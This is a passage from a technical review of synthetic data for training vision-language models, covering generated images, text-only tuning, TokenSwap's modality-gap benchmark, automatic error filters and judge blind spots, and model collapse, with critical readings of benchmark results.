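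Next, each model tries to solve the new problem. The consensus score counts how many reach the intended answer:

C = Σₖ 1[pₖ = a], for k = 1 to K

Here pₖ is the answer that model k gives to the question and picture, a is the intended answer, and K is 4. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If the intended answer is 12 and the models answer 12, 15, 12 and 9, C is 2.

The system drops problems with a score of 0 because the picture or the question is probably faulty. Problems with a score of 1, 2 or 3 are solvable but hard enough that the models disagree on them. The system analyses these disagreements and uses what it finds to revise the instructions for later problems. The process runs for up to ten rounds per starting example.

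The resulting dataset has 20,000 problems. The team used it to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers and the right format. They compared several versions of the data on MathVista:

| Training | MathVista score |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2 |
| Stable Diffusion images | 66.3 |
| Nano Banana images | 67.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro images | 70.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro with group generation | 73.0 |
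| The same with the consensus filter | 74.6 |
| The full method, with revised instructions | 75.6 |

Better image generators gave better results. Switching to Nano Banana Pro produced a gain over no training, and the group's method of writing and selecting problems added nearly twice that amount. The filter itself added 1.6 points.

A second comparison used real problems from MM-Eureka, an open collection. Training on 2,000 of them gave a score of 72.2, training on 2,000 synthetic problems gave 73.3, and training on all 4,000 gave 74.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that synthetic data can both replace and complement real data.

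### How far the MathVista results go

Both comparisons rest on a single benchmark, MathVista. Its usual version has 1,000 questions, so the synthetic problems' lead over the real ones amounts to only 11 questions, and the apparent harm from Nano Banana's pictures to only three. Neither difference is strong evidence without repeated runs. The 1.9-point drop with Stable Diffusion is somewhat more convincing, and it is consistent with that generator's known trouble with precise details.

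The mixed training set was also twice as large as the others. Its score of 74.6 may reflect a benefit from combining real and synthetic problems, or only the benefit of training on 4,000 problems instead of 2,000. A run with 4,000 problems of one kind would have helped to separate these two explanations.

The finished model's average over eight scores from six benchmarks rose from 48.1 to 52.0, and every score improved. The model scored 47.8 on CharXiv's reasoning questions, while comparable models trained by reinforcement learning on real data scored 41.0 or less. Some of those models scored higher on two mathematics tests, MathVerse and MathVision. Synthetic images therefore seem most competitive where the real training sets were narrow.

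It is less clear that the pictures themselves were responsible. DeepSeek-R1 is a text-only model, but the formula treats its answer as a response to both the picture and the question. The description of the method doesn't explain how DeepSeek-R1 judged pictures. If it received only the question, the problems it solved didn't need the picture. If it received the image prompt or another description, it was checking that text, not what Nano Banana Pro had drawn. Either way, its vote isn't evidence that the picture is right.

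The other three models can also answer without using the picture. In one of the paper's examples of a mismatch, the question begins by describing a right triangle, its 90° angle and two equal sides. When the text gives all the conditions, a strong model can solve the problem while ignoring a badly drawn triangle, and one such correct answer is enough to keep the example.

Faulty problems can also pass the filter by luck. If a wrong picture left four models guessing independently among four options, there would be a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) that at least one matched the intended answer. A stricter threshold would remove more faulty problems, but also the hard ones the method is meant to find. A better safeguard would be to run the models again without the picture and drop the problems they still solve.

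Verifiable rewards also make the student less sensitive to wrong labels than supervised training would. Under GRPO, a wrong label often has no effect because none of the student's eight attempts matches it. This protection fails when the wrong answer is easy to guess. If one attempt matches a wrong label, its advantage is about +2.65, which strongly reinforces the wrong answer. The results therefore don't show that the same images would work as well for ordinary instruction tuning.

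### Genesis, which edits the scene to change the answer

*Genesis* (2026), published in October, describes a way to make answers depend more on the image. Its pipeline starts from an existing image and question and edits the image so that the correct answer changes. One training question is how many objects are left after removing all large rubber spheres and all big shiny cylinders. In a scene of six objects, the answer is 4. If the editor deletes the grey cube from the image, the answer to the same question becomes 3.

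A model first identifies which of the scene's attributes the reasoning depends on. These, here the objects' shapes, sizes and materials, must stay fixed apart from the chosen edit, while others, such as lighting and background, can vary. An image editor, such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, then makes the edit.

Two Qwen models each read the answer from the edited picture, and the system keeps the example only if their answers match, at least one answer has reasonably high confidence, and the fixed attributes are intact. This is better than trusting the prompt because it checks what the editor actually drew. However, the instructions to both models give the intended answer before the question about the actual one, so both may return a number that they wouldn't have reached by counting.

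In the second stage, the system makes four variants of each accepted picture. The objects might appear on a different table, in different light or from another angle, while the logic of the answer stays the same. A model checks each variant with four yes-or-no questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a short chain of reasoning that ends in the supplied answer. Together the two stages should teach a student model which changes in a picture affect the answer.

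The team trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL on this data, using a reward for the final answer and a smaller one for the quality of the reasoning. The results are uneven:

| Test | 4B model | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 36.0 → 53.9 | 41.4 → 56.7 | 47.9 → 66.5 |
| MMMU | 63.3 → 63.4 | 63.6 → 66.0 | 68.2 → 75.4 |
| MathVista | 74.3 → 77.6 | 78.2 → 78.8 | 82.9 → 82.4 |
| HallusionBench | 71.2 → 72.5 | 72.2 → 73.0 | 75.0 → 74.6 |
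| UNREAL | 12.8 → 14.2 | 17.5 → 19.1 | 24.3 → 25.7 |

The gains on MMMU-Pro are large, but the smallest model, which gained 17.9 points there, gained almost nothing on MMMU, the test from which MMMU-Pro was developed. Part of this difference could come from a change in how the models handle MMMU-Pro's longer list of answer options.

UNREAL is the most relevant test. The team built it with the same pipeline but used separate questions, and its scenes contradict common sense so that a model can't rely on prior knowledge to answer. People checked all 600 examples. If the training had made the models depend much more on images, their UNREAL scores should have risen clearly, but each model gained only about 1.5 points, or eight to ten questions.

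The experiments don't isolate the effect of the edited images either, because they compare reward designs, training algorithms and training stages, but not edited images with unedited ones. The reward for reasoning also comes from Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, which can judge whether the steps are coherent and match a reference but not whether they describe the image. Changing the answer by editing the image is a sound idea, but it should be tested more directly.

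### When generated pictures help and when they harm

Generated images help when they fill a particular gap in the training data and the fact that the answer depends on has been confirmed. Without that confirmation, they can be worse than no extra training. Zhou and colleagues trained one model on 1,000 checked examples about orientation and another on 1,000 unchecked ones. The first model improved on four of the five reported tests. The second got worse on three, including MathVista, where it scored 2.6 points below the first.

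Liu and colleagues found something similar with SynthVLM's older generator. After projector training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.8 on MMBench with 100,000 selected generated images, 63.5 with the same number of unselected ones, and 66.2 with real images, so generated images beat real ones only after selection. The 13-billion-parameter model did equally well with real images and unselected generated ones, scoring 67.5 with each.

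A model can check its own training examples without help from a stronger one. In another VisionFoundry experiment, an open generator made the images and Qwen2.5-VL-3B checked the examples it was then trained on. Its score on MMVP pairs rose from 35.3 to 40.7, compared with 42.0 for the version that used Google's models. Deciding whether an image fits a short statement is probably easier than answering an open question about it, which would explain why a small model can filter data it still learns from.

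Generated images can be better training data than real photographs when the questions are the same. Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to caption real photographs, a language model to write questions from the captions, and an image generator to make new images from the same captions. Training on the generated images gave a CV-Bench-3D score 2.6 points higher than training on the photographs, probably because the generated images prominently show what the captions describe, while the photographs contain much that the captions leave out. The advantage might disappear if the questions came from the photographs themselves.

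Drawing images with code is safer when lengths, angles and values must be exact. Image generators are more useful for cluttered, realistic or unusual scenes where the answer is short and easy to see. They also work well for making several realistic pictures that have different answers to the same question. Mixing generated images with real data seems sensible. In a comparison using 4,000 examples in total for each mix, half VisionFoundry and half LLaVA data gave better results on perception tests than LLaVA data alone, with similar scores on other tests.

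## Language data without images

Text is the easiest data to prepare for training a multimodal model, because nobody has to find, draw or check an image. It also takes less compute to train on, since an image takes up 576 tokens in a typical LLaVA-style model, far more than a sentence. Developers often mix some text-only examples into instruction tuning so that the model doesn't lose what it learned as a language model. A more ambitious approach is to replace much of the image data with text.

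How well text-only data works depends on what the model has to learn. Answer formats and general knowledge may carry over. For example, a model that has learned to reply with a single letter can do so whether or not the question includes a picture. Reasoning may partly carry over if the model gets the right facts from the picture. Text can't teach recognition, because no description of a heron links the word "heron" to the vectors that an image encoder produces from a picture of one. Another stage of training has to supply that link.

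### Training on text embeddings

One early method borrows the link from CLIP's vectors for images and sentences, also called embeddings. CLIP's training on captioned images brings matching images and sentences closer together than mismatched ones. Gu, Clark and Kembhavi (2022), in *I can't believe there's no images!*, used this to train a language model on sentences and then test it on pictures. Their method, CLOSE, comes down to two lines:

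in training: answer = f(T(s) + noise, q)

in use: answer = f(E(x), q)

T and E are CLIP's text and image encoders, both frozen, and f is the language model with a small input layer. During training, f might receive the vector for the sentence s, "a dog asleep on a red sofa", and a question q about the sofa's colour. After training, it receives the vector for a photograph x instead. If both vectors represent the scene in the same way, f can answer questions about the photograph using what it learned from text.

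CLIP's vectors for images and sentences form two separate clusters. The average cosine similarity between a COCO image and its own caption is only 0.26, lower than the 0.35 average between two unrelated captions. This can happen because CLIP is trained only to place an image closer to its own caption than to other captions. Image vectors are therefore unfamiliar inputs to a model trained on sentence vectors. Gu and colleagues add random noise to the sentence vectors during training to spread them out, so that they overlap more with the image vectors.

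| Test | Text only, no noise | Text only, with noise | Trained on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 16.4 | 80.5 | 113.2 |
| News captions | 32.1 | 80.8 | 105.7 |
| Whether a picture supports a sentence | 68.2% | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Questions about photographs (VQA 2.0) | 60.2% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

The caption scores use CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written captions. Noise had a very large effect on caption scores but almost no effect on VQA 2.0. The remaining loss was smallest on the test of whether a picture supports a sentence, a skill that a model can learn almost completely from text.

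The distance between the clusters can have little effect on caption quality. When Gu and colleagues shifted all the sentence vectors toward the images, the similarity of matching pairs rose from 0.26 to 0.62, but the caption score fell from 94.4 to 92.8. They suggest that a constant shift does little harm because it preserves the sentence vectors' relative positions.

A later captioning system seems to contradict this. Fonseca, Martins and Rocha (2025), in *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction*, adjusted the sentence vectors to match the mean and spread of image vectors, and the caption score rose from 79.3 to 103.4. But their system also searches 16 million captions for those closest to the image and passes them to the language model. They attribute most of the gain to better search results, which makes sense because the search directly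 compares vectors from the two clusters. Even with the correction, the system still performs well below models trained on matched images and captions.

CLOSE trains without images only in its final stage, because CLIP had already learned from captioned images what things look like. A stronger encoder of the same type raised the caption score from 95.4 to 101.7, while a larger language model lowered it to 93.9. This fits the view that visual recognition comes from the encoder. SEA, a safety method covered later, also trains on embeddings instead of real images.

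### Two meanings of "modality gap"

Researchers use the term "modality gap" both for the separation between CLIP's clusters and for a drop in a model's accuracy when it receives the same content as images instead of words. From here on, the term refers only to the drop in accuracy. The two don't always occur together. CLOSE works fairly well although its clusters are far apart, and a model can read an image perfectly and still answer worse than it does from text.

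Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found a case of the latter by turning written problems into images. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 93.6% correctly from text and 30.7% from images. It could read the words in the images, since it scored 94.8% when it first transcribed each image and then solved the problem from the transcript. When answering directly from images, it mostly skipped the working, so its answers averaged 32 characters, compared with 617 for text.

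The researchers addressed this by training the model on synthetic data it had generated itself. They collected its correct worked answers to the text versions and paired them with the image versions. After training, accuracy on the image versions rose to 92.7%, and accuracy on the text versions hardly changed.

However, a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. When Sun and colleagues trained the same model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gap between its text and image accuracy shrank from 7.4 points to 0.5, mostly because text accuracy fell from 78.4% to 72.2%. Image accuracy rose by less than a point. Images also don't always lower accuracy. All five models tested on questions about scientific papers did better with images of the pages than with the extracted text.

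### Replacing image examples with text

*MLAN* (Tu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of language-heavy tuning. It gave every model 186,000 instruction examples and varied only the share without images. The text examples came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks, and the image examples came from Vision-Flan. The 6% and 25% text shares follow the recipes of LLaVA-1.5 and Cambrian-1, respectively, and MLAN's own recipe uses 75%.

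| Share of text | Training tokens | 3B model, image tests | 3B model, text tests | 8B model, image tests | 8B model, text tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction tuning | – | 42.6 | 58.8 | 49.6 | 66.5 |
| 6% | 117 million | 57.5 | 58.7 | 59.5 | 65.5 |
| 25% | 101 million | 58.6 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 67.8 |
| 75% | 60 million | 59.1 | 64.5 | 62.3 | 71.6 |

The models trained on 75% text were trained on about a quarter as many images as those trained on 6% text, but they scored higher on both the image and text tests. They scored about the same on the image tests as the models trained on 25% text, and their training took 41% fewer tokens.

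A 3-billion-parameter model tuned only on text scored 47.0 on the image tests, compared with 57.6 for one tuned only on images. The text-tuned model improved slightly on the untuned model, but some of that gain probably came from learning to answer properly, since the untuned model gave the same yes-or-no answer to every question in two of the five tests. Adding even 12.5% text to the image data sharply improved scores on both text and image tests. As the share of text grew further, text scores kept rising, while image scores peaked and then declined slightly.

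The image examples that MLAN dropped may have contributed little. Dong and colleagues got better results from a small selection of Vision-Flan than from the whole dataset, so part of MLAN's success could come from using fewer image examples. Training on MLAN's 46,500 image examples without the added text would separate this effect from the effect of the text.

The choice of tests also favours text-only data. They cover general knowledge, science questions and simple recognition, but Tu and colleagues acknowledge that they left out captioning and reading text in images. The models could still tell whether an object was in a photograph, which suggests that the encoder and the projector stage had already supplied basic recognition. The tests don't show whether the models can also handle receipts or charts, which require fine visual detail.

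### How far reasoning carries over

Several projects have improved scores on image tests by training only on written reasoning. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) reports that training on 1,000 text-only examples raised scores on four tests, including MathVista and MMMU, and slightly lowered them on a fifth. It uses the best checkpoint for each tuned model, which slightly inflates the gains. The model in *X-Reasoner* (2025), also trained on text alone, beat earlier 7-billion-parameter models trained on reasoning about images. *VOLD* (2025) describes a related method that combines reinforcement learning with guidance from a text-only teacher on the student's own answers.

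These scores can rise even if a model gets no better at using images. Lee and colleagues' system could answer many MMMU-Pro questions without the pictures, and a model that reasons better should do better on such questions whether or not it uses the images.

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, separated visual reasoning from perception by pretraining language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then giving them all the same image training. Visual reasoning improved steadily as the share of code, mathematics and science text rose to about 75%. Text describing how things look helped only in small amounts. The benefit to reasoning appeared with three different image encoders, while perception results varied by encoder.

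In a separate experiment, they removed examples from the image instruction data. Removing perception examples did the most damage to reading text and charts, while removing reasoning examples did much less harm overall. The text mixture had modest effects, though. In a search over 30 mixtures, each at least half reasoning text, average scores ranged only from 30.7 to 32.7.

Geometry allows a cleaner test, because a diagram and a paragraph can convey exactly the same facts. For *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built 926 problems in both forms. They removed from each question any fact shown in the diagram, and added short questions to check whether a model could read individual facts, such as the size of an angle. Training on written reasoning mainly improved accuracy on the paragraph versions, while later reinforcement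 learning with images improved accuracy on both.

Text-only training also improved answers to the short questions about diagrams. Chung and colleagues think that the models had learned to reconsider their first reading of an image, since words such as "Wait" appeared more often in answers that training had corrected. Text could plausibly help with perception this way, but reconsidering can only correct a misreading when the image features contain the right information. The study also compares public models that differ in many ways besides their use of text, so it can't establish what caused the improvement.

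### TokenSwap, or pictures in place of words

Text-only training can therefore raise scores on image tests and still help more with words than with pictures. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) measures that difference by replacing words in written questions with pictures. A language model picks out words in an MMLU question that a picture could represent, and an image generator draws each one. In one question, pictures replaced "cards", "aces" and "gas tank", and 11 of 42 models answered the written version correctly but the picture version wrongly.

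The team first checks that each picture fits its place in the sentence. It then uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer three versions of the question, and keeps the question only if

correct(original words) = 1

correct(chosen words deleted) = 0

correct(captions of the pictures in place of the words) = 1

The second condition serves much the same purpose as a visual necessity score, because it removes questions that the model can answer without the swapped words. The third checks that the pictures convey enough to recover the meaning. The finished benchmark has 1,516 questions and 6,946 pictures.

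All 42 models did worse with pictures. Scores fell by an average of 19.6 points, with drops ranging from 4.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average and the others 25.5. The same contrast appears within one model family, where Qwen3-VL-4B lost 18.4 points and its reasoning version lost 10.9. Asking non-reasoning models to think step by step did not reliably reduce the drop.

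Two controls help explain the fall. In the first, the team kept all the words and put blank white images before the question, to test whether longer input caused the fall. In the second, it replaced the chosen words with images of the same words in print.

| Model | Words | Words plus blank images | Printed words as images | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
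| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 88.9% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 92.3% | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7% | 71.4% | 69.0% | 52.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3% | 93.8% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| InternVL3-1B | 50.2% | 49.3% | 29.7% | 28.4% |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0% | 70.2% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

Blank images changed accuracy by no more than a point, so length didn't cause the drop. For seven of the nine models, printed words lowered accuracy by at most 7 points, and most of the drop came from having to work out what a natural picture stands for. The other two models, InternVL3-1B and LLaVA-OV-7B, lost almost as much accuracy with printed words as with pictures, so they struggle with any image in the middle of a sentence.

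Some of the fall must come from unclear pictures. Two people chose the intended concept from four options for 92.0% and 89.2% of a sample of 213 pictures. The wrong options were easy to rule out, which makes these scores generous, although Hua and colleagues call the measure conservative for the same reason. Questions contain more than four pictures on average, so many may include one that a careful person could misread. But unclear pictures can't explain most of the average fall, because the best models lost only 4 to 6 points on the same questions.

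The size of the gap also depends on the filter. Rebuilding the benchmark with GPT-5-mini as the filtering model raised Gemini 3 Flash's gap from 4.2 to 7.7 points, though the ranking of the nine models tested stayed the same.

### Adding the same data with and without pictures

The team then used the method to make training data. It took requests and answers from Magpie-Pro, a synthetic text collection, and replaced some words in the requests with generated pictures, leaving the answers unchanged. This produced 116,722 examples with an average of 1.75 pictures each. The team dropped the last two checks to keep the process affordable, so some of these pictures may add little.

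Starting from Qwen2-VL-7B's pretrained weights, the researchers compared three training sets:

| Post-training data | Modality gap |
|---|---|
| LLaVA's instruction data | 23.2 points |
| The same, plus the Magpie examples as text | 26.8 points |
| The same, plus the Magpie examples with pictures | 16.7 points |

The last two sets have the same requests and answers, so the difference of about 10 points comes from the pictures. A smaller replication with InternVL3-8B shows which side of the gap moved:

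| Post-training data | Text accuracy | Picture accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's instruction data | 74.1% | 43.8% | 30.3 points |
| Plus text | 75.3% | 42.9% | 32.4 points |
| Plus text with pictures | 74.8% | 51.8% | 23.0 points |

The swapped pictures raised picture accuracy by 8 points and left text accuracy almost unchanged, so this gap shrank because the model improved on pictures. The effect of plain text is much less certain, since picture accuracy fell by 0.9 points, or about 14 questions, which could easily be chance. The gap did widen in both model families, and Hua and colleagues suggest that text-only training biases a model toward text. But the InternVL3 figures fit a milder explanation just as well: the model learned a little from the text that didn't help it with pictures.

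The benefit of the swapped pictures may also be narrow. LLaVA's data seldom uses a picture as a noun in the middle of a sentence, so the model may have partly learned to handle an unusual format. Its score on GQA, a test of ordinary questions about photographs, went from 63.8 to 63.9. Training on pictures of printed words improved word recognition from 90.0% to 92.7%, but didn't help with natural pictures.

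### Higher scores and a wider gap

MLAN's results seem to favour more text, and TokenSwap's seem to warn against it. They are compatible, because MLAN measures accuracy and TokenSwap measures a difference between two accuracies:

change in gap = change in text accuracy − change in picture accuracy

Text data can improve a model's accuracy on both text and images but widen the gap between them if text accuracy improves more. MLAN's 8-billion-parameter model roughly fits this pattern. Increasing the share of text data from 6% to 75% raised its average by 6.1 points on text tests and 2.8 on image tests. The two sets of tests use different questions, so the difference between their scores isn't a modality gap in TokenSwap's sense, but the results show how both findings can hold.

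The experiments also had different starting points. Tu and colleagues began with language models that had no instruction tuning and only a brief projector stage, so the models had a lot to learn from text instructions. Tu and colleagues also replaced image examples with text, while Hua and colleagues kept all the image examples and added text. Testing MLAN's three mixtures on TokenSwap's paired questions would show whether language-heavy tuning widens the gap when the total amount of data is fixed.

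Developers should consider absolute scores before the gap, since a model can have a small gap by being equally bad at both. Text is an efficient way to teach answer formats, knowledge and reasoning. When a request mentions something that a picture can show clearly, replacing the mention with the picture teaches the same thing and also trains the model to use the image.

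## Catching errors in generated data

A picture swapped into a sentence teaches the right connection only if it shows the right thing, and much the same goes for all the data described so far. Captions mention objects that aren't there, image generators draw the wrong number of chairs, and a program working from a poor scene graph miscounts. Nobody can inspect millions of examples by hand, so developers rely on automatic checks. Four kinds are common:

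| Check | What a pass establishes | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | The text and the picture are about roughly the same things | A wrong number, colour or position |
| Trained quality classifier | The example resembles the good ones in the classifier's training data | Errors unlike those in its training data |
| Claim-by-claim check | Other models agree with each claim | Mistakes that those models share, and omissions |
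| Judge model | A model finds the whole answer acceptable | Fluent mistakes that the judge would also make |

None of them measures whether an example needs its picture, which is the purpose of VisNec's score.

### Similarity scores and quality classifiers

CLIPScore, which SynthVLM used to choose its pictures, takes the least compute of these checks. It compares the whole picture with the whole caption, so it can catch a caption attached to the wrong photograph but barely changes when one detail is wrong. The score can also rise while captions get worse. In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) repeatedly retrained a captioning model on its own captions. CLIPScore rose for the first three rounds and passed that of human captions, although the model's sentences were becoming less grammatical.

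Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, instead trained a small multimodal model, UniFilter, to predict quality directly. This required examples of known quality, so they had Claude 3 Sonnet write captions for 40,000 real web images at four levels. For a photograph of a brown dog on a beach, the levels might look like this:

| Score | What the prompt asked for | Invented example |
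|---|---|---|
| 0 | A caption unrelated to the image | "A city skyline at night" |
| 1 | Remarkable errors | "Two cats asleep on a beach" |
| 2 | One wrong property | "A black dog runs along a wet beach" |
| 3 | An accurate, detailed caption | "A brown dog runs along a wet beach, with low waves behind it" |

They did the same for 40,000 web documents that mix text with several images, which CLIPScore can't handle. UniFilter outputs one number, and training minimises the squared difference between that number and the intended level. The final version uses a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and scores 130 examples a second, about as fast as CLIPScore.

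UniFilter picked the intended level for 94.8% of held-out examples. Claude wrote nearly all of those examples too, so the figure mainly shows that UniFilter recognises errors that Claude was asked to introduce. If Claude misread a picture while writing a "good" caption, the caption was still labelled 3, and UniFilter learned to accept the mistake.

In a more practical test, each filter selected the best 30% of 128 million web captions, and the team trained identical models on the selections. Across five tests of questions about pictures, the model trained on UniFilter's selection averaged 31.3, compared with 28.7 for a strong CLIP-based filter and 30.4 for the best version of an earlier trained filter. The classifier is evidently better than a similarity score at filtering web captions. Generated captions are harder to filter because few of them describe the wrong picture altogether.

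### Checking one claim at a time

Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *HalluciDoctor*, broke each generated answer into small claims and tested them separately. One answer in LLaVA's data, for example, mentions "a few traffic lights" that aren't in the photograph. A parser extracts the objects, attributes and relations from the answer, and ChatGPT writes a question about each. Three multimodal models answer the question from the picture. A further model, B, then rates from 0 to 1 how well each reply aₓ matches the original claim a:

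consistency = (B(a, a₁) + B(a, a₂) + B(a, a₃)) / 3

If a claim's average rating is below 0.5, ChatGPT deletes it and tidies the sentence. Ratings of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 average 0.4, so ChatGPT deletes the mention of traffic lights.

The method relies on models disagreeing when a claim is false, so it fails when they make the same mistake. Yu and colleagues noticed that invented objects are often ones that commonly appear with something in the picture, as cars do with roads. Models trained on similar photographs learn the same association. If two of the three models report a car on an empty road, the ratings might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the claim is kept. R1-SyntheticVL's consensus check has the same weakness. Such checks can also remove a correct claim because two weak models overlooked a small object, and they can't find what an answer leaves out.

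Later work uses one stronger model for the whole job. In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to split captions into visual details and judge each one. In Recap-DataComp-1B, a large set of machine-written captions, 24.9% of the details were wrong, and only 29.7% of the captions had no wrong detail. A higher share of CapsFusion's captions, 72.3%, had no wrong detail, but its captions averaged only 2.6 details, and 14% of those were wrong. Captions with fewer details have fewer chances for error, so the share of error-free captions is only meaningful alongside the amount of detail.

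### Judge models and shared blind spots

A judge model receives the image and the whole answer and returns a score or a critique. It can assess qualities that can't be checked claim by claim, such as whether an explanation addresses the question. *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* warns that judges may favour fluent explanations and give too little weight to the image, exact wording or numbers. The survey adds that a repaired answer can read better and still contain the original error.

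*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges miss. Gemini 3 Pro wrote long captions for 1,000 images, and people corrected the factual errors. About 63% of the captions had at least one error, ranging from 26% for nature photographs to 90% for film posters. The team then asked various models to copy each original caption and mark the wrong words.

For comparison, the team used Gemini 3 Flash to plant new errors in the corrected captions. They then had GPT-5.2 check the captions without the image and removed any errors it found, so that detecting the rest would require the image.

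| Judge | Share of wrong words found, real errors | Share found, planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 16% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 61% |

The judges also raised many false alarms. Of the words that Gemini 3 Pro marked in its own captions, only about 13% were wrong.

The gap probably arises because planted errors mostly change details that Gemini 3 Pro had described correctly, so a current model can detect them. The real errors are ones that such a model made itself. Copying a long caption and marking exact words is awkward, but this can't explain the gap because the format was the same for both kinds of error. Models from other companies did little or no better on the real errors, so the problem isn't specific to Gemini. One caption listed a Safari icon in a Mac's dock, where it normally appears. The icon wasn't there,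 but most judges missed the error.

The judges ranked in nearly the same order on planted errors as on real ones. Planted errors are therefore useful for choosing a judge, but not for estimating how many errors it will miss. They may also be worse than real errors for training error detectors. In *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025), a detector trained on 500 examples with human-marked errors scored 55.6% on a combined measure of precision and recall, while one trained on 500 synthetic examples scored 42.5%. UniFilter was trained on planted errors, so it probably has the same weakness. Judges that score safety tests can also miss some kinds of errors.

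The cost of a shared blind spot is easy to underestimate. Suppose a developer has one million generated examples, 10% of them faulty, and a filter that removes 80% of the faulty examples and 5% of the good ones:

| | Faulty examples left | Good examples left | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10% |
| After the filter | 20,000 | 855,000 | 2.3% |
| After a filter that shares the teacher's blind spot | 60,000 | 855,000 | 6.6% |
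| After two such filters | 52,000 | 812,250 | 6.0% |

The third row assumes that the blind spot covers half of the faults. The filter catches none of those 50,000 and 80% of the other 50,000, so 60,000 faults remain. Adding another filter with the same blind spot hardly helps, even if its other decisions are independent, and it discards a further 42,750 good examples.

The developer might not notice. If a judge with this blind spot audited the data in the third row and caught every other fault, it would report an error rate of 1.1% instead of 6.6%. A small sample checked by people is therefore more useful than a second check by a similar model.

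### How a teacher's errors reach the student

The ordinary training loss rewards a false statement in a reference answer exactly as it rewards a true one. Yu and colleagues estimated the errors in LLaVA's 158,000 generated examples, then tuned MiniGPT-4, an early multimodal model, on the original data and on the version that HalluciDoctor had cleaned. The figures are shares of sentences with an error:

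| Type of error | Original data | Student trained on it | Cleaned data | Student trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object not in the picture | 28.1% | 35.0% | 8.3% | 19.6% |
| Wrong relation | 36.0% | 34.8% | 20.7% | 20.5% |
| Wrong attribute | 33.7% | 26.3% | 17.1% | 21.9% |

The student made fewer errors of every type after training on cleaner data. It still named absent objects more than twice as often as its cleaned training data did, so the data wasn't the only source of its errors. The rates for the data are rough because other models supplied many of the labels used to calculate them. The student's total score on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, rose from 1,149 to 1,207, so cleaning didn't make it less capable.

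Pretraining captions show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues at Tencent trained copies of the same model on 20 million captions each, from different sources, and had GPT-4o check the captions the models then wrote. In Recap-DataComp-1B, 29.7% of captions were free of errors, and the model trained on it wrote error-free captions 33.8% of the time. For Tencent's cleaner set, the figures were 77.9% and 73.9%. After identical instruction tuning, the gap between the two models narrowed but remained large, with 43.6% and 71.9% of their captions free of errors. The two sets used different images, which may explain some of the gap, but a 28-point difference after further training is good evidence that errors persist.

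### Model collapse

Inherited error needs only one round of training, in which the student learns the teacher's mistake, while model collapse builds up over several rounds. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define model collapse as the decline of generative models as successive generations train on more and more generated data. Rare things tend to disappear first. If one caption in a thousand mentions a heron, a sample of 1,000 generated captions has a 37% chance of mentioning none. A model that learns only from such a sample may never mention herons, even if every caption in it is true.

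Hu and colleagues studied the process in two older models, the captioner BLIP-2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. They took 1,000 captioned photographs from COCO and ran ten rounds of training. In each round, the captioner generated new captions for the same photographs and was trained on those captions. In a separate loop, the image generator generated new pictures from the COCO captions and was trained on those pictures.

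The generated pictures became less varied and more saturated, and their backgrounds lost detail. Pictures of people in various occupations also included more women. Reducing the saturation after each round moved most occupations back towards their original gender balance, which suggests that the shift came from a drift in colour rather than the captions. The pictures matched their captions better, partly because they contained fewer details that the captions didn't mention.

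The captioner's vocabulary, by contrast, grew, and its captions became more varied. They also became less fluent and less like human captions, but a score that depends more on content than on grammar improved until the fifth round, then declined. Loss of variety is therefore not a reliable warning sign for captioning models.

The team also looked for remedies other than adding real data. In the table, FID measures how far a set of pictures is from real ones, so lower is better. BLEU-4 measures overlap with human captions, so higher is better.

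| Training loop | Image generator, FID after ten rounds | Captioner, BLEU-4 after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Own output only | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| A frozen model of the other type relabels the output | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Own output mixed with that of a different frozen model | 194.2 | 0.071 |
| Captioner and image generator both keep training on shared output | 312.5 | 0.009 |

"Relabelling" here means having a frozen captioner describe each newly drawn picture, or a frozen image generator draw a picture for each new caption. The frozen models helped because they didn't drift along with the other model. When both models kept changing, each learned the other's errors. Using more computation per picture also gave better pictures after ten rounds.

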